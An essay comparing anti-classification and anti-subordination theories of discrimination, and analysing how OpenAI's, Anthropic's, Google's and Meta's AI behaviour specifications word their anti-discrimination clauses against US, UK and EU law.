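# Fixed lists of protected traits or purpose-based principles: how to tell an AI what it must not discriminate on

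## Two theories of what makes discrimination wrong

A behaviour specification is a document in which a developer says how its AI model should act. The developer uses it to train the model and to evaluate the result. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls Claude's a constitution. These documents need a rule on discrimination because people ask models to do work that discrimination law regulates, such as ranking job applicants, drafting a tenancy policy or flagging suspicious insurance claims. People also ask for jokes, stories and opinions about other people, which statutes mostly don't cover.

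"Discriminate" originally meant only to tell things apart, and nobody can rank job applicants without doing that. So whoever drafts a rule against discrimination has to say which distinctions are wrongful. One way is to list protected traits, such as race, religion and sex, which a law or specification forbids as grounds for treating people differently. The other is to state the rule's purpose and let the model judge which distinctions violate it.

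This drafting choice reflects an older argument about why discrimination is wrong. Most of that argument has taken place among American lawyers, because the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution promises everyone "the equal protection of the laws" without naming any trait, so judges had to develop a theory of what it forbids. The two competing theories are anti-classification and anti-subordination.

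### Anti-classification

Anti-classification is the theory that discrimination is wrong because it treats people differently on the basis of certain traits. The victim is an individual, such as a qualified applicant who would have gotten a job if the employer had not considered her race. It does not matter whether she is Black or white, or whether the employer meant well.

The most famous statement of this view is Justice John Marshall Harlan's, that the Constitution is "color-blind". He wrote it in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), as the only dissenter when the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that segregated railway carriages. A century later, a majority of the Court had built a doctrine on something like that idea. Kermit Roosevelt, in the *University of Chicago Law Review Online*, finds the theory in three principles from *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), a case about a federal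 scheme that rewarded contractors for hiring minority-owned firms. Skepticism means that judges examine every racial classification closely. Consistency means that they examine it just as closely whether it burdens white people or Black people. Congruence means that they hold the federal government and the states to the same standard.

*Parents Involved* (2007) illustrates the doctrine, and *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) discusses the case for its bearing on software. Seattle let pupils choose their high school. When too many chose the same one, and its racial balance was more than 10 percent away from the district's, the district used race as a tiebreaker and admitted whichever pupils would bring the school nearer to balance. The aim was integration, and the tiebreaker sometimes favoured white pupils and sometimes others. The Court still struck the scheme down, and Chief Justice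 John Roberts wrote that the way to end racial discrimination "is to stop discriminating on the basis of race".

The case for this position is serious and rests largely on distrust. Officials who sort people by race nearly always believe that they have a good reason, and the opinion in *Parents Involved* rejects the idea that judges can reliably tell the benign reasons from the harmful ones: "History should teach greater humility." A ban that applies regardless of motive does not require anyone to make that distinction. Another argument is fairness to the individual. People do not choose their race, and it has no bearing on whether they can do the job. Even an accurate statistic about the group does not answer this objection, because the objection is to being judged as a member of a group. Ho and Xiang give two examples from sex discrimination law. The Supreme Court held that a pension plan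 could not charge women more, although women in the relevant population lived five years longer on average. It also struck down a higher minimum drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2 percent of men in the age bracket for drink-driving and only 0.18 percent of women.

Finally, the rule is fairly easy to check. An auditor can ask whether the trait was used in the decision without first having to determine how well each group is doing in society.

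### Anti-subordination

Anti-subordination is the theory that discrimination is wrong because it creates or deepens the low standing of a group. Its founding text is "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause" (1976) by Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale. Fiss criticized what he called the antidiscrimination principle, which is close to what later writers call anti-classification. Under this principle, the trait a law uses must suit the law's purpose. But laws are full of criteria that fit their purposes badly, and judges let most of them pass. The principle cannot by itself explain why a bad fit matters so much when the criterion is race. Fiss thought the explanation lay in what had happened to Black Americans as a group, and that the law should reflect this openly.

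He proposed instead a "group-disadvantaging principle", under which the state may not adopt a law or practice that aggravates or perpetuates the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group. Such a group must be a social group, meaning that it has an identity apart from its particular members and that their well-being and sense of themselves are tied to its standing. Passengers who happen to share a railway carriage are not a social group in this sense. The group must also have been in a low position for a long time and have little political power to change that.

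Ruth Colker's "Anti-Subordination Above All" (1986) gave the theory its usual name and applied it to sex as well as race. Colker contrasted it with an "anti-differentiation" perspective, which holds that it is wrong to treat individuals differently because of their race or sex. The anti-subordination perspective holds that it is wrong for some groups to have a subordinate status because they lack power in society as a whole. She argued that anti-subordination should govern, so that a policy is objectionable only if it perpetuates racial or sexual hierarchy, whether or not it mentions race or sex.

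The theory is best at explaining how disadvantage passes from one part of life to another. In *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* (2018), Fiss discusses Gaston County, North Carolina, where officials required voters to pass a literacy test, which the Supreme Court barred in 1969. The test applied to everyone, but the authorities had deliberately given Black residents worse schools, so it turned an injury in education into an injury in voting. This could happen without anyone at the polling station considering a voter's race, so a theory concerned only with classification has trouble explaining what was wrong. For Fiss, racial discrimination is one of several ways of keeping a group down, and the wrong is the subordination itself.

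The encyclopedia entry *Racial Discrimination* describes the dispute as one between "process" and "effects". Defenders of process object that an employer who uses a fair and useful test has done nothing blameworthy, and that constitutional rights belong to persons, not groups. Defenders of effects reply that a court order to change a test governs future conduct and need not imply that anybody is to blame, and that a person's standing depends heavily on the standing of the group others identify them with. The reply about groups seems like common sense for slavery and segregation, which were imposed on people as a group, but it is weaker for groups with looser ties.

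 (Correction: that last sentence contains a slip. It should read: "The reply about groups is convincing for slavery and segregation, which worked on people as a group, and weaker for groups with looser ties.")

The theory also needs a way to determine which groups count. Fiss argued that laws against immigrants create a class of pariahs. A critic in Boston Review replied that Fiss still had to explain why non-members of a political community are entitled to equal treatment. The critic thought the antidiscrimination principle, which Fiss had set aside, provided the explanation.

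Both theories give the same result in the central cases. As Driver (2024) points out, segregated schools both classified pupils by race and marked Black people as inferior, so *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) has the same outcome under either theory. The results differ when a neutral practice harms a low-status group, and when someone uses a trait to help such a group.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

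US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which may not correspond to the two theories. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of a protected trait, while disparate impact is when a neutral practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification.

The impact doctrine, whose future in federal law is now in dispute, goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court barred an employer from using educational and test requirements that shut out Black workers and had no proven link to the job. *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* gives the procedure that courts then developed:

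1. The worker shows that a test excludes a disproportionate number of Black applicants.
2. The employer must then show that the test is reasonably designed to measure job performance, or lose it.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another test measures performance equally well and excludes fewer Black applicants.

Disparate treatment looks like anti-classification in practice, but it also covers cases with no visible classification. *Racial Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who sets a sophisticated verbal test for manual work because he expects it to keep Black applicants out. The test doesn't mention race, yet courts treat race as the real criterion. Some bans on disparate treatment also protect only one side. The federal statute on age discrimination covers workers of 40 and over, and in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court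 held that younger workers cannot use it to challenge an employer's preference for older ones. That limit looks much more like concern for a vulnerable group than like anti-classification.

Disparate impact doctrine stops well short of anti-subordination. A job-related test with no better alternative remains lawful, however much it deepens a group's disadvantage. A believer in anti-classification can also accept the doctrine as a way of catching hidden motives, since an employer who keeps using a useless test that excludes Black applicants may well want to exclude them. Fiss has a good answer to that reading. The Court in *Griggs* assumed good faith, and step 3 makes even an honest employer look for a less exclusionary test, which would be an odd requirement if the doctrine were only meant to catch hidden motives.

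The doctrines can also conflict. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because no Black candidate would have won promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this attempt to avoid a disparate impact was itself disparate treatment. Computer scientists have often overlooked such complications. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) observes that the technical literature tends to equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable and disparate impact with unequal outcomes. It also observes that machine learning has concentrated on anti-classification and neglected anti-subordination.

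### What counts as a classification?

Balkin and Siegel (2003), in *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, argued that the two theories are less independent than they look. A ban on racial classification applies only once someone decides that a practice classifies by race, and the wording of the ban does not settle which practices do. When a university counts race as one factor among many in admissions, courts find a classification. When police look for a suspect whom a witness described as Black, or an agency considers race in placing a child for adoption, courts have often found none, although in all these cases an official uses race in deciding how to treat someone. Balkin and Siegel attribute the difference partly to judgments about subordination, which depend on which practices people regard as degrading and whose complaints have been heard.

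In Oneonta, New York, in 1992, the victim of an attack described the attacker as a young Black man, and police then questioned hundreds of non-white people. A federal appeals court held that the police had acted on a description and had not classified people by race.

Other cases support the same conclusion. In 1883 the Supreme Court upheld an Alabama law that punished interracial couples more severely than others, because both partners received the same punishment. But in 1967 the Court held in *Loving v. Virginia* that a ban on interracial marriage classified people by race and was designed to maintain white supremacy. In 1974 it held that a state insurance scheme that excluded pregnancy did not classify by sex, because it separated pregnant women from everyone else. It soon interpreted the employment statute in a similar way, and Congress overruled that interpretation in 1978.

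Concern about subordination also shapes an earlier step, the choice of traits. Courts closely examine only the classifications they call suspect, which they picked partly by looking for a history of prejudice. According to *unequal protection* (2014), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, this scrutiny was meant to raise vulnerable classes to a level of equal treatment that other groups took for granted. The Court only later equated burdens on white people with burdens on Black and Latino people. *The Prejudice of Caste* argues that Harlan's dissent also states the anti-subordination principle, which readers miss when they quote its line about colour-blindness and pass over its attack on caste.

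The natural reply is that a formal rule restrains people even if its edges are vague, as every rule's are in hard cases. If judgments about subordination go into drawing the boundary once, in public, the official who applies it need not make them again. An official who must decide each time whether a practice deepens subordination has much more discretion, and the idea can support opposite conclusions. In *Adarand*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that racial preferences stamp minorities with a "badge of inferiority", an anti-subordination argument against a programme that its supporters defended on the same grounds.

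The 2023 Harvard admissions case is a fair test of this reply. In *The Trouble with Classifications* (2024), Huq breaks an anti-classification rule into two steps: a court defines a category of forbidden terms, then looks for one in the challenged law. At oral argument the justices struggled with the second step. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether a university classifies by race when it considers an essay about facing racial discrimination, and Justice Barrett asked about racial identity as a source of pride. Counsel for the challengers answered that universities could consider such things but not "race itself", a rule that Huq complains the Court adopted without explanation. Roberts wrote that universities may weigh what an applicant says about how race affected her life, but warned them not to use essays to rebuild the system the Court had struck down, which leaves admissions officers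 to work out how to tell the two apart.

Yet the rule did settle a great deal. Universities now know that they may not give an applicant extra weight for ticking a box marked "Black". Balkin and Siegel take their examples from litigation, and people litigate the unclear cases, so we cannot infer from the examples how often the rule is unclear in ordinary use. Their argument is strong against anyone who thinks that a list of forbidden traits can be written without a view about subordination, but much weaker against someone who wants that view settled before an official or a model applies the list.

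### Theory and form are separate choices

The argument from restraint, moreover, supports lists in general. It does not support anti-classification in particular. A list of disadvantaged groups also spares an official the work of deciding who is subordinate. A drafter therefore has two decisions to make, one about the theory and one about the form of the rule, and can combine them in four ways. In the wording of a specification they might look like this:

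| | Anti-classification | Anti-subordination |
|---|---|---|
| **List** | Do not take race, religion or sex into account. | Do not disadvantage members of the following groups. |
| **Principle** | Treat people differently only for reasons that bear on the decision. | Do not deepen the disadvantage of a group that already has low standing. |

Many constitutions list protected traits. *Constitutionalizing Women's Equality* (Sullivan, 2002) quotes Germany's, under which nobody shall be "prejudiced or favored" because of sex. The word "favored" means that the rule prohibits advantages based on sex as well as disadvantages.

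India has a list that protects in only one direction. Its constitution provides for an official schedule of castes that suffered under untouchability, and a 1989 statute punishes a range of abuses against members of these scheduled castes and of the scheduled tribes, but only when the offender belongs to neither. A police officer applying the statute checks whether the victim's caste is in the schedule and needs no theory of hierarchy. The same constitution also bars the state from discriminating against any citizen on an ordinary list of traits, including caste, so one legal system can use both kinds of list.

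Singapore's courts apply a principle of relevance. The constitution forbids discrimination based on religion, race, descent or place of birth. Someone who complains of discrimination on another trait can rely on the general guarantee of equality, and judges then ask whether the law draws an intelligible distinction and whether that distinction is reasonably related to the law's purpose. Fiss's group-disadvantaging principle is the standard example of a principle against subordination. *Identity as Proxy* goes further in the same direction. It describes a possible equal protection doctrine based on the values that categories such as race and gender are meant to serve, without using the categories to determine what is permissible.

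It helps to separate the choice of theory from the choice of form, because which matters more depends on the request. Suppose a company asks a model for selection criteria for a mentoring scheme open only to women engineers. The list of traits would prohibit the scheme, but a list of disadvantaged groups that includes women would allow it, as would the principle against deepening disadvantage, so the result depends mostly on the theory. Now suppose a landlord wants the model to mark down applicants who grew up in foster care. Neither list would prohibit this unless its drafter had thought of foster care. The relevance principle would, because a childhood in care is irrelevant to whether someone pays the rent, and the principle against deepening disadvantage probably would too, so the form matters more in this case.

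The relevance principle does not settle the case of the mentoring scheme. Sex is irrelevant to whether an engineer would benefit from a mentor, but highly relevant if the aim is to bring more women into engineering. Because relevance depends on the aim, a model applying this principle has to decide which aims are acceptable, and the theories disagree about that.

Lists usually go with anti-classification because a rule against using a trait has to name it, and anyone can then check whether the trait entered the decision. Standing in society is harder to list because it varies from place to place and changes over time, so people who care about subordination tend to write down a purpose and leave the rest to judgment. American law departs from this pattern. Federal employment law forbids decisions made because of race and other named traits, which suits anti-classification, but courts accepted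 claims under it based on effects. The Fourteenth Amendment has no list and promises equal protection in general terms, which suits Fiss's theory far better, but since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) a plaintiff suing under it has had to prove an intention to discriminate.

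## What AI companies' behaviour specifications say about discrimination

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to discriminate by "protected" traits or characteristics, but neither company's clause lists them. These rules refer instead to a list that somebody else wrote, an approach that the four combinations don't quite cover. The model has to work out the list from what it knows of the law, or from a looser sense of which traits people usually protect.

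### OpenAI's fairness clause

In the "Uphold fairness" clause of its Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. When the model helps someone make a decision, it should not "discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or the context requires it. OpenAI's example of such a requirement is an age limit on a service. The model should also apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations.

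Most of this wording is anti-classification. "Ignore irrelevant details" states the relevance principle. "Show preference" rules out favouring a group as well as disfavouring it, much as "favored" does in the German constitution, and the clause applies regardless of a group's standing in society.

OpenAI's rule is harder to classify, because it combines a principle with a reference to an unwritten list. "Protected traits" presumably means the traits that the law protects, but countries protect different ones. "Demographic details" is even broader, since statisticians count income and schooling as demographic. A model that helps a bank assess a loan can hardly ignore income, and it may consider it only because the rule makes an exception for context.

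However, the word "required" makes the exception look narrow. A country's law may allow a mentoring scheme for women engineers without requiring one. If a company sets up such a scheme and uses the model to sort the applications, sensible readers could disagree about whether the context requires the model to prefer women.

The clause also gives little guidance on neutral criteria. Suppose an employer asks for a filter that drops every applicant with a gap of more than a year in their work history. The filter uses no demographic details, but it will probably exclude more women than men. The model can object only on the ground that a gap may be an irrelevant detail. If the gap predicts something the employer needs, the model can no longer object on that ground. It also has no instruction to look for another filter that would exclude fewer women, although American courts consider such alternatives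 in disparate impact cases.

In OpenAI's example of the clause, a user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem out of five. The user gives the student's name as Mike, and the model awards a 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The model complies with the clause if it awards another 5 and violates it if it awards a 4.5. In this swap test, only the trait signalled by the name changes, so any difference in the score must come from the name or from chance.

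The proof-grading example illustrates the test well but gives little guidance on applying the rule. Nobody thinks a name affects whether a proof is sound, so the model never has to decide what is relevant, which is the difficult part. OpenAI has said that its examples usually sit near an important decision boundary, but this one doesn't. Both submissions also appear in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier score. If a teacher marked thirty proofs in thirty separate conversations, the model couldn't see its earlier scores, and no single score would look wrong.

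In the other example, a user asks for average scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by ethnicity and by parents' education. The model should look up the scores and report them (1228 for Asian students and 1083 for white students in 2024), and note that schooling and family circumstances influence the differences. Refusing counts as a violation. So the clause restricts how the model uses a trait when someone is making a decision, but allows it to discuss the trait.

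### Who can switch it off

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and "Uphold fairness" has the highest, "root". Root rules bind the model even if a user or developer (a business or programmer who builds a product on the model) tells it otherwise. Below root come rules that OpenAI can vary between products, then instructions from developers and users, and finally guidelines that the model may drop when the context suggests it.

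OpenAI's original Model Spec, from 2024, had a line about encouraging fairness and kindness and discouraging hate, which the blogger Mowshowitz covered at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The line was only a default, so developers could override it. By February 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Uphold fairness" was one of what OpenAI then called platform-level rules, which developers could not change.

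Because the clause is now a root rule, a developer can't override it, but can supply context, which is one of the two things that can justify a preference. If a women's refuge instructs the model to shortlist only women as night staff, the instruction could be an attempt to override the rule or a fact that makes the exception apply. The model has to judge which, and a company that wants to favour young applicants for no good reason can phrase its instruction in the same way.

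A rule next to the fairness clause prohibits hateful content directed at protected groups. Its list of groups ends in "etc.", so the list is open, but the rule includes no test for what else belongs on it. The rule covers what the model writes, so it applies to the jokes and stories that the fairness clause leaves out. The theory behind it depends on the meaning of "protected groups". The rule is symmetrical if everybody belongs to a protected group, because everybody has a race and a sex, but it leans towards anti-subordination if the phrase means groups that need protecting.

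OpenAI's published commitments come closer to addressing subordination. They rule out using its models for persecution or "targeted or scaled exclusion". Neither phrase refers to a trait, and both describe things done to groups of people, usually by someone more powerful. But these are promises about how OpenAI will shape and deploy its models, in an overview meant mainly for human readers, and they offer little that a model could apply when marking job applications.

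### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An August 2026 update dealt mainly with relationships between the model and teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and the limits of what the model can do, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger update on 29 October reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

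Fairness is not one of the five values. The closest is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Concern for the people affected helps those who never talk to the model, such as a job applicant. Following social norms can prevent discrimination or support it, since discrimination has often been a social norm. But OpenAI made its guidance on norms a default, so a root rule on fairness would override it.

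The move towards principles is smaller than the new headings may suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The commitments on persecution and exclusion were unchanged, and the levels of authority were much the same. He still sees the document as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character, and he thinks this difference may have grown. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases, which is also true of the Mike and Maria example. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully follow the document.

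### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its current approach, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. The document is addressed to Claude and mostly covers what Claude should care about and how it should weigh one consideration against another. Very little of it is about discrimination.

The most specific provision is a default against illegal discrimination "based on protected characteristics". It is one of several user protections that operators, the businesses that build on Claude, cannot remove. If a bank uses Claude to run its loan service and tells it to quote worse terms to customers with foreign surnames, Claude should refuse.

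This is a list by reference. Anthropic leaves the contents to the law and the model may not add to them, so at any given place and time the list is as closed as the local statute makes it. The theory of discrimination also comes from the law. Where a statute forbids neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects, those practices count as illegal discrimination. Where a statute protects only one side, as India's does for the scheduled castes, Claude's rule does too. Anthropic avoids choosing between the theories, but its rule changes with the jurisdiction. The rule also assumes that Claude knows which jurisdiction it is operating in, and conversations seldom include that information.

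The default protects only users. When an employer asks Claude to rank job applicants, the employer is the user and the applicants are third parties. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to third parties' interests, and a Claude that is "broadly ethical" would presumably not help a user break employment law. But discrimination law mostly deals with cases like this one, and here the applicants depend on that general commitment because no specific clause protects them.

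The constitution's section on avoiding harm makes the general commitment somewhat more specific by listing values for Claude to weigh when a request could hurt someone. These include fairness, equality and the protection of vulnerable groups. Equality fits either theory, but protecting vulnerable groups is closer to anti-subordination, because it depends on a group's situation and doesn't extend to groups that aren't vulnerable. The list also includes values such as privacy and creative work, and it doesn't rank any of them. Few laws prohibit the landlord from marking down applicants who grew up in foster care, so Claude would probably weigh these values in deciding whether to help.

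### Rules or judgment

Anthropic deliberately left much to Claude's judgment. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they object that rules fail to anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. They generally prefer judgment for two reasons. First, Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic can trust it as people trust an experienced professional, without a checklist. Second, teaching a model even a narrow behaviour can change its broader idea of what it is. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

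This could easily happen with discrimination. A model trained never to mention race might treat race as a taboo subject and refuse a doctor's question about sickle-cell disease. OpenAI's SAT example is meant to prevent much the same mistake. But Askell and colleagues support the claim about training with an illustration, and experiments are needed to test whether judgment generalises better than rules.

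Anthropic's constitution also describes when the benefits of rules outweigh their drawbacks: when errors are so severe that predictability and evaluation become critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Discrimination seems to meet at least some of these conditions. A single rejected application rarely reveals bias, so an auditor has to compare many decisions against a standard fixed beforehand. People who want to discriminate also tend to give a respectable reason, such as their customers' preferences. Anthropic's own criteria therefore support a decent case for a firmer rule on hiring and lending than the constitution contains.

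OpenAI, by contrast, argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that even a highly capable model needs detailed rules and can't work out its conduct from a goal like "be helpful and safe" alone. The company says intelligence can replace such rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but can't determine which trade-offs to make between values that people dispute. It also says written rules let outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and give them a specific text to challenge. OpenAI adds that a model has access only to the current conversation, which rarely reveals the user's full situation.

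These are good arguments for a precise clause on discrimination, and "Uphold fairness" is not very precise. Someone who objects that the model favoured a veteran over an equally qualified civilian can't tell from the text whether veteran status is a protected trait, a demographic detail or a relevant fact. The two companies' positions on discrimination are closer than their general philosophies suggest. They differ more in authority and coverage, since OpenAI's clause binds the model in any decision it helps with, including decisions about people outside the conversation.

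### Anthropic's principles of 2023

In May 2023 Anthropic published the principles behind an earlier Claude, which included a list of protected traits. During training, the model picked whichever of two possible answers better fitted a principle, and Anthropic trained on those choices. Under one principle, it had to choose the answer that was least racist and sexist, and least discriminatory on further grounds taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948: language, religion, political or other opinion, national or social origin, property, birth "or other status".

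The last phrase makes the list open, which matters because the declaration's named grounds leave out disability, age and sexual orientation, so these are covered only as another status. The list also includes property and political opinion, which many discrimination statutes omit. The theory of discrimination behind it is less clear, because "least discriminatory" compares two answers and a model can't apply it without already having a concept of discrimination.

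Later that year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. One of the resulting principles favoured answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. A swap test can't check for this, because people with different needs should get different answers. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. The two sets of principles differed in many ways, so the result can't be attributed to the disability principle or any other single principle.

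### Other developers

More companies now publish behaviour specifications, and Microsoft issued one in September 2026. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

In 2024, Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app ruled out answers that dehumanise people or advocate discriminating against them because of a legally protected characteristic. Like Anthropic, Google used the law's list of protected characteristics. But the rule limited what Gemini could advocate, and a model can mark Maria down without advocating discrimination.

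Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbids discrimination in employment, credit, housing and other essential goods and services. It lists these settings but no protected traits. This is sensible in one way, since unfair treatment does the most damage in those settings, but it leaves open what counts as discrimination within them. The policy is also a condition of use, so it limits what people may do with Llama but doesn't specify how Llama should answer.

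| Clause | Traits named | Open or closed | Exceptions | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fairness (2025) | None; "demographic details or protected traits" | Unclear | Where law or context requires | Nobody |
| OpenAI, hateful content (2025) | A list of groups ending in "etc." | Open | Analysis and translation of such content | Nobody |
| Askell and colleagues, illegal discrimination (2026) | None; "protected characteristics" | As closed as the local law | Whatever the law allows | Not operators |
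| Askell and colleagues, values to weigh (2026) | None; vulnerable groups in general | Open | Other values may outweigh them | Depends on Claude's judgment |
| Anthropic, principle from the Universal Declaration (2023) | Race and sex by implication, and seven or so more | Open ("other status") | None | Nobody; used in training |
| Google, Gemini guidelines (2024) | None; legally protected characteristics | As closed as the law | Not part of the rule | Google |
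| Meta, Llama policy (2024) | None; settings such as housing | Open as to traits | None | Meta, as licensor |

### The human-rights criticism

Lawyers have criticised Anthropic's move away from the Universal Declaration. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, published on a University of Oxford site, Mor, Abend and colleagues object that the 2026 constitution does not build on human rights law.

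The objection has some force on discrimination. The meaning of "protected characteristics" differs between the United Kingdom and Singapore, while a human rights standard is at least meant to be the same everywhere. Human rights bodies have also spent decades considering when different treatment is justified, a question that the phrase "contextually required" leaves to the model. For example, the United Nations Human Rights Committee accepts a difference in treatment if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate under the treaty it oversees. A drafter could include that test in a specification in one sentence.

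Askell and colleagues' reasons for preferring judgment suggest some objections to using human rights law. Human rights treaties mainly bind governments, and their drafters did not have a chatbot's work in mind, such as deciding whether a joke about accountants is mean. A model that had learned the treaties as a set of constraints might also apply them rigidly, which is the failure Anthropic wants to avoid. These are good reasons not to make human rights law the whole of the constitution, but they are less convincing as reasons not to use it for this one clause, where Anthropic already defers to outside law and has chosen the kind that varies most from place to place.

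## What the law requires and how it is changing

A clause that takes its list of protected traits from the law, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, changes whenever the law does. In the United States, the federal government and fourteen states now disagree about when an unequal outcome is illegal.

### The traits that statutes name

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main American statute on discrimination at work. Britain put nearly all of its discrimination law into the Equality Act 2010. The European Union has several directives, which require member states to pass their own laws and allow them to go beyond the directives' requirements.

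| Law | Traits named | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Employment |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation | Work, services, public functions, housing, education, associations (not every trait in every setting) |
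| EU race directive (2000) | Racial or ethnic origin | Employment, education, healthcare and social protection, goods and services including housing |
| EU employment directive (2000) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Employment |
| EU sex equality directives (2004 and 2006) | Sex | Employment, goods and services |

Other American employment statutes add disability, genetic information and age (40 and over), according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). All these lists are closed, but courts in some other countries may extend theirs.

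Whether discrimination is illegal depends on the setting as much as the trait. A hotel that turns away a gay couple breaks the law in Britain. The EU directives cover sexual orientation only at work, so in the EU the couple's protection depends on whether the member state has gone further. The American federal statute on hotels covers only race, colour, religion and national origin, so there the couple would have to rely on state law. A model told to respect "protected characteristics" therefore can't work out what is illegal from a list of traits alone.

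Courts can also change what a listed trait means. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, and that trans people are protected under the separate heading of gender reassignment. Both rulings changed or settled what a clause against illegal discrimination requires, without adding a trait to a list.

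### How a disparate impact claim works

All these laws forbid disparate treatment and restrict disparate impact, which European lawyers call indirect discrimination. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to include a version of the three-step procedure that followed *Griggs*. To see how the procedure works, suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply to the employer whose filter drops anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history.

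1. The claimant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The filter passes 400 men and 300 women, which is 80 percent and 60 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference.
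2. The employer must then show that the filter is job related and consistent with business necessity. It might have records showing that people who return after a long gap make more mistakes in their first year.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. A short skills test might predict mistakes just as well and pass 78 percent of the men and 74 percent of the women, a ratio of about 0.95.

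*Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) illustrates why the first step is hard. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most of the cannery jobs went to non-white people and most of the other jobs to white people, but the Supreme Court said they also had to isolate the practice responsible. The 1991 statute lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated, which may help people challenge a model that ranks applicants on hundreds of signals.

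British and EU law put more of the burden on the employer, who has to show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The employer will struggle to show this if a less harmful method would work. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had lower pass rates on a promotion test, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap.

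A model that scores one application can't do any of these steps, because it has neither the pass rates nor the alternatives. It can warn the employer that a filter often excludes more women than men, or suggest checking the rates. But whether the filter is illegal depends on facts outside the conversation.

### The American dispute

In April 2024 the Justice Department and other federal agencies announced that existing discrimination law applied to automated systems. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already published advice on how software could cause a disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, and he told agencies to give its enforcement low priority.

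The fullest legal argument for that policy is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memo of 9 June from the lawyers who advise the executive branch. They argue that the Constitution guarantees equal laws but not equal results. In their view, nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears liability will watch the racial results of its hiring and adjust them. New Haven did this when it threw out its firefighters' test results in *Ricci*. They conclude that the government may not pressure employers to make decisions based on race, because it may not order them to.

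The memo interprets Title VII's impact provisions as a way of detecting hidden intent. It does not conclude that they are void, but its interpretation changes each step of a claim. Claimants need strong proof that the particular practice caused the disparity. Employers need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and the memo presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are job related. An alternative must work equally well, and the claimant loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. On this reading, the employer with the work-gap filter would probably win at step 2 by giving a plausible reason, without any records.

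Fiss's objection that the Court in *Griggs* assumed good faith applies to this reading too. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk that Duke Power intended to discriminate, because it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point, but the Court did not rely on it. It is also a stretch to read "business necessity" as covering whatever a business finds convenient.

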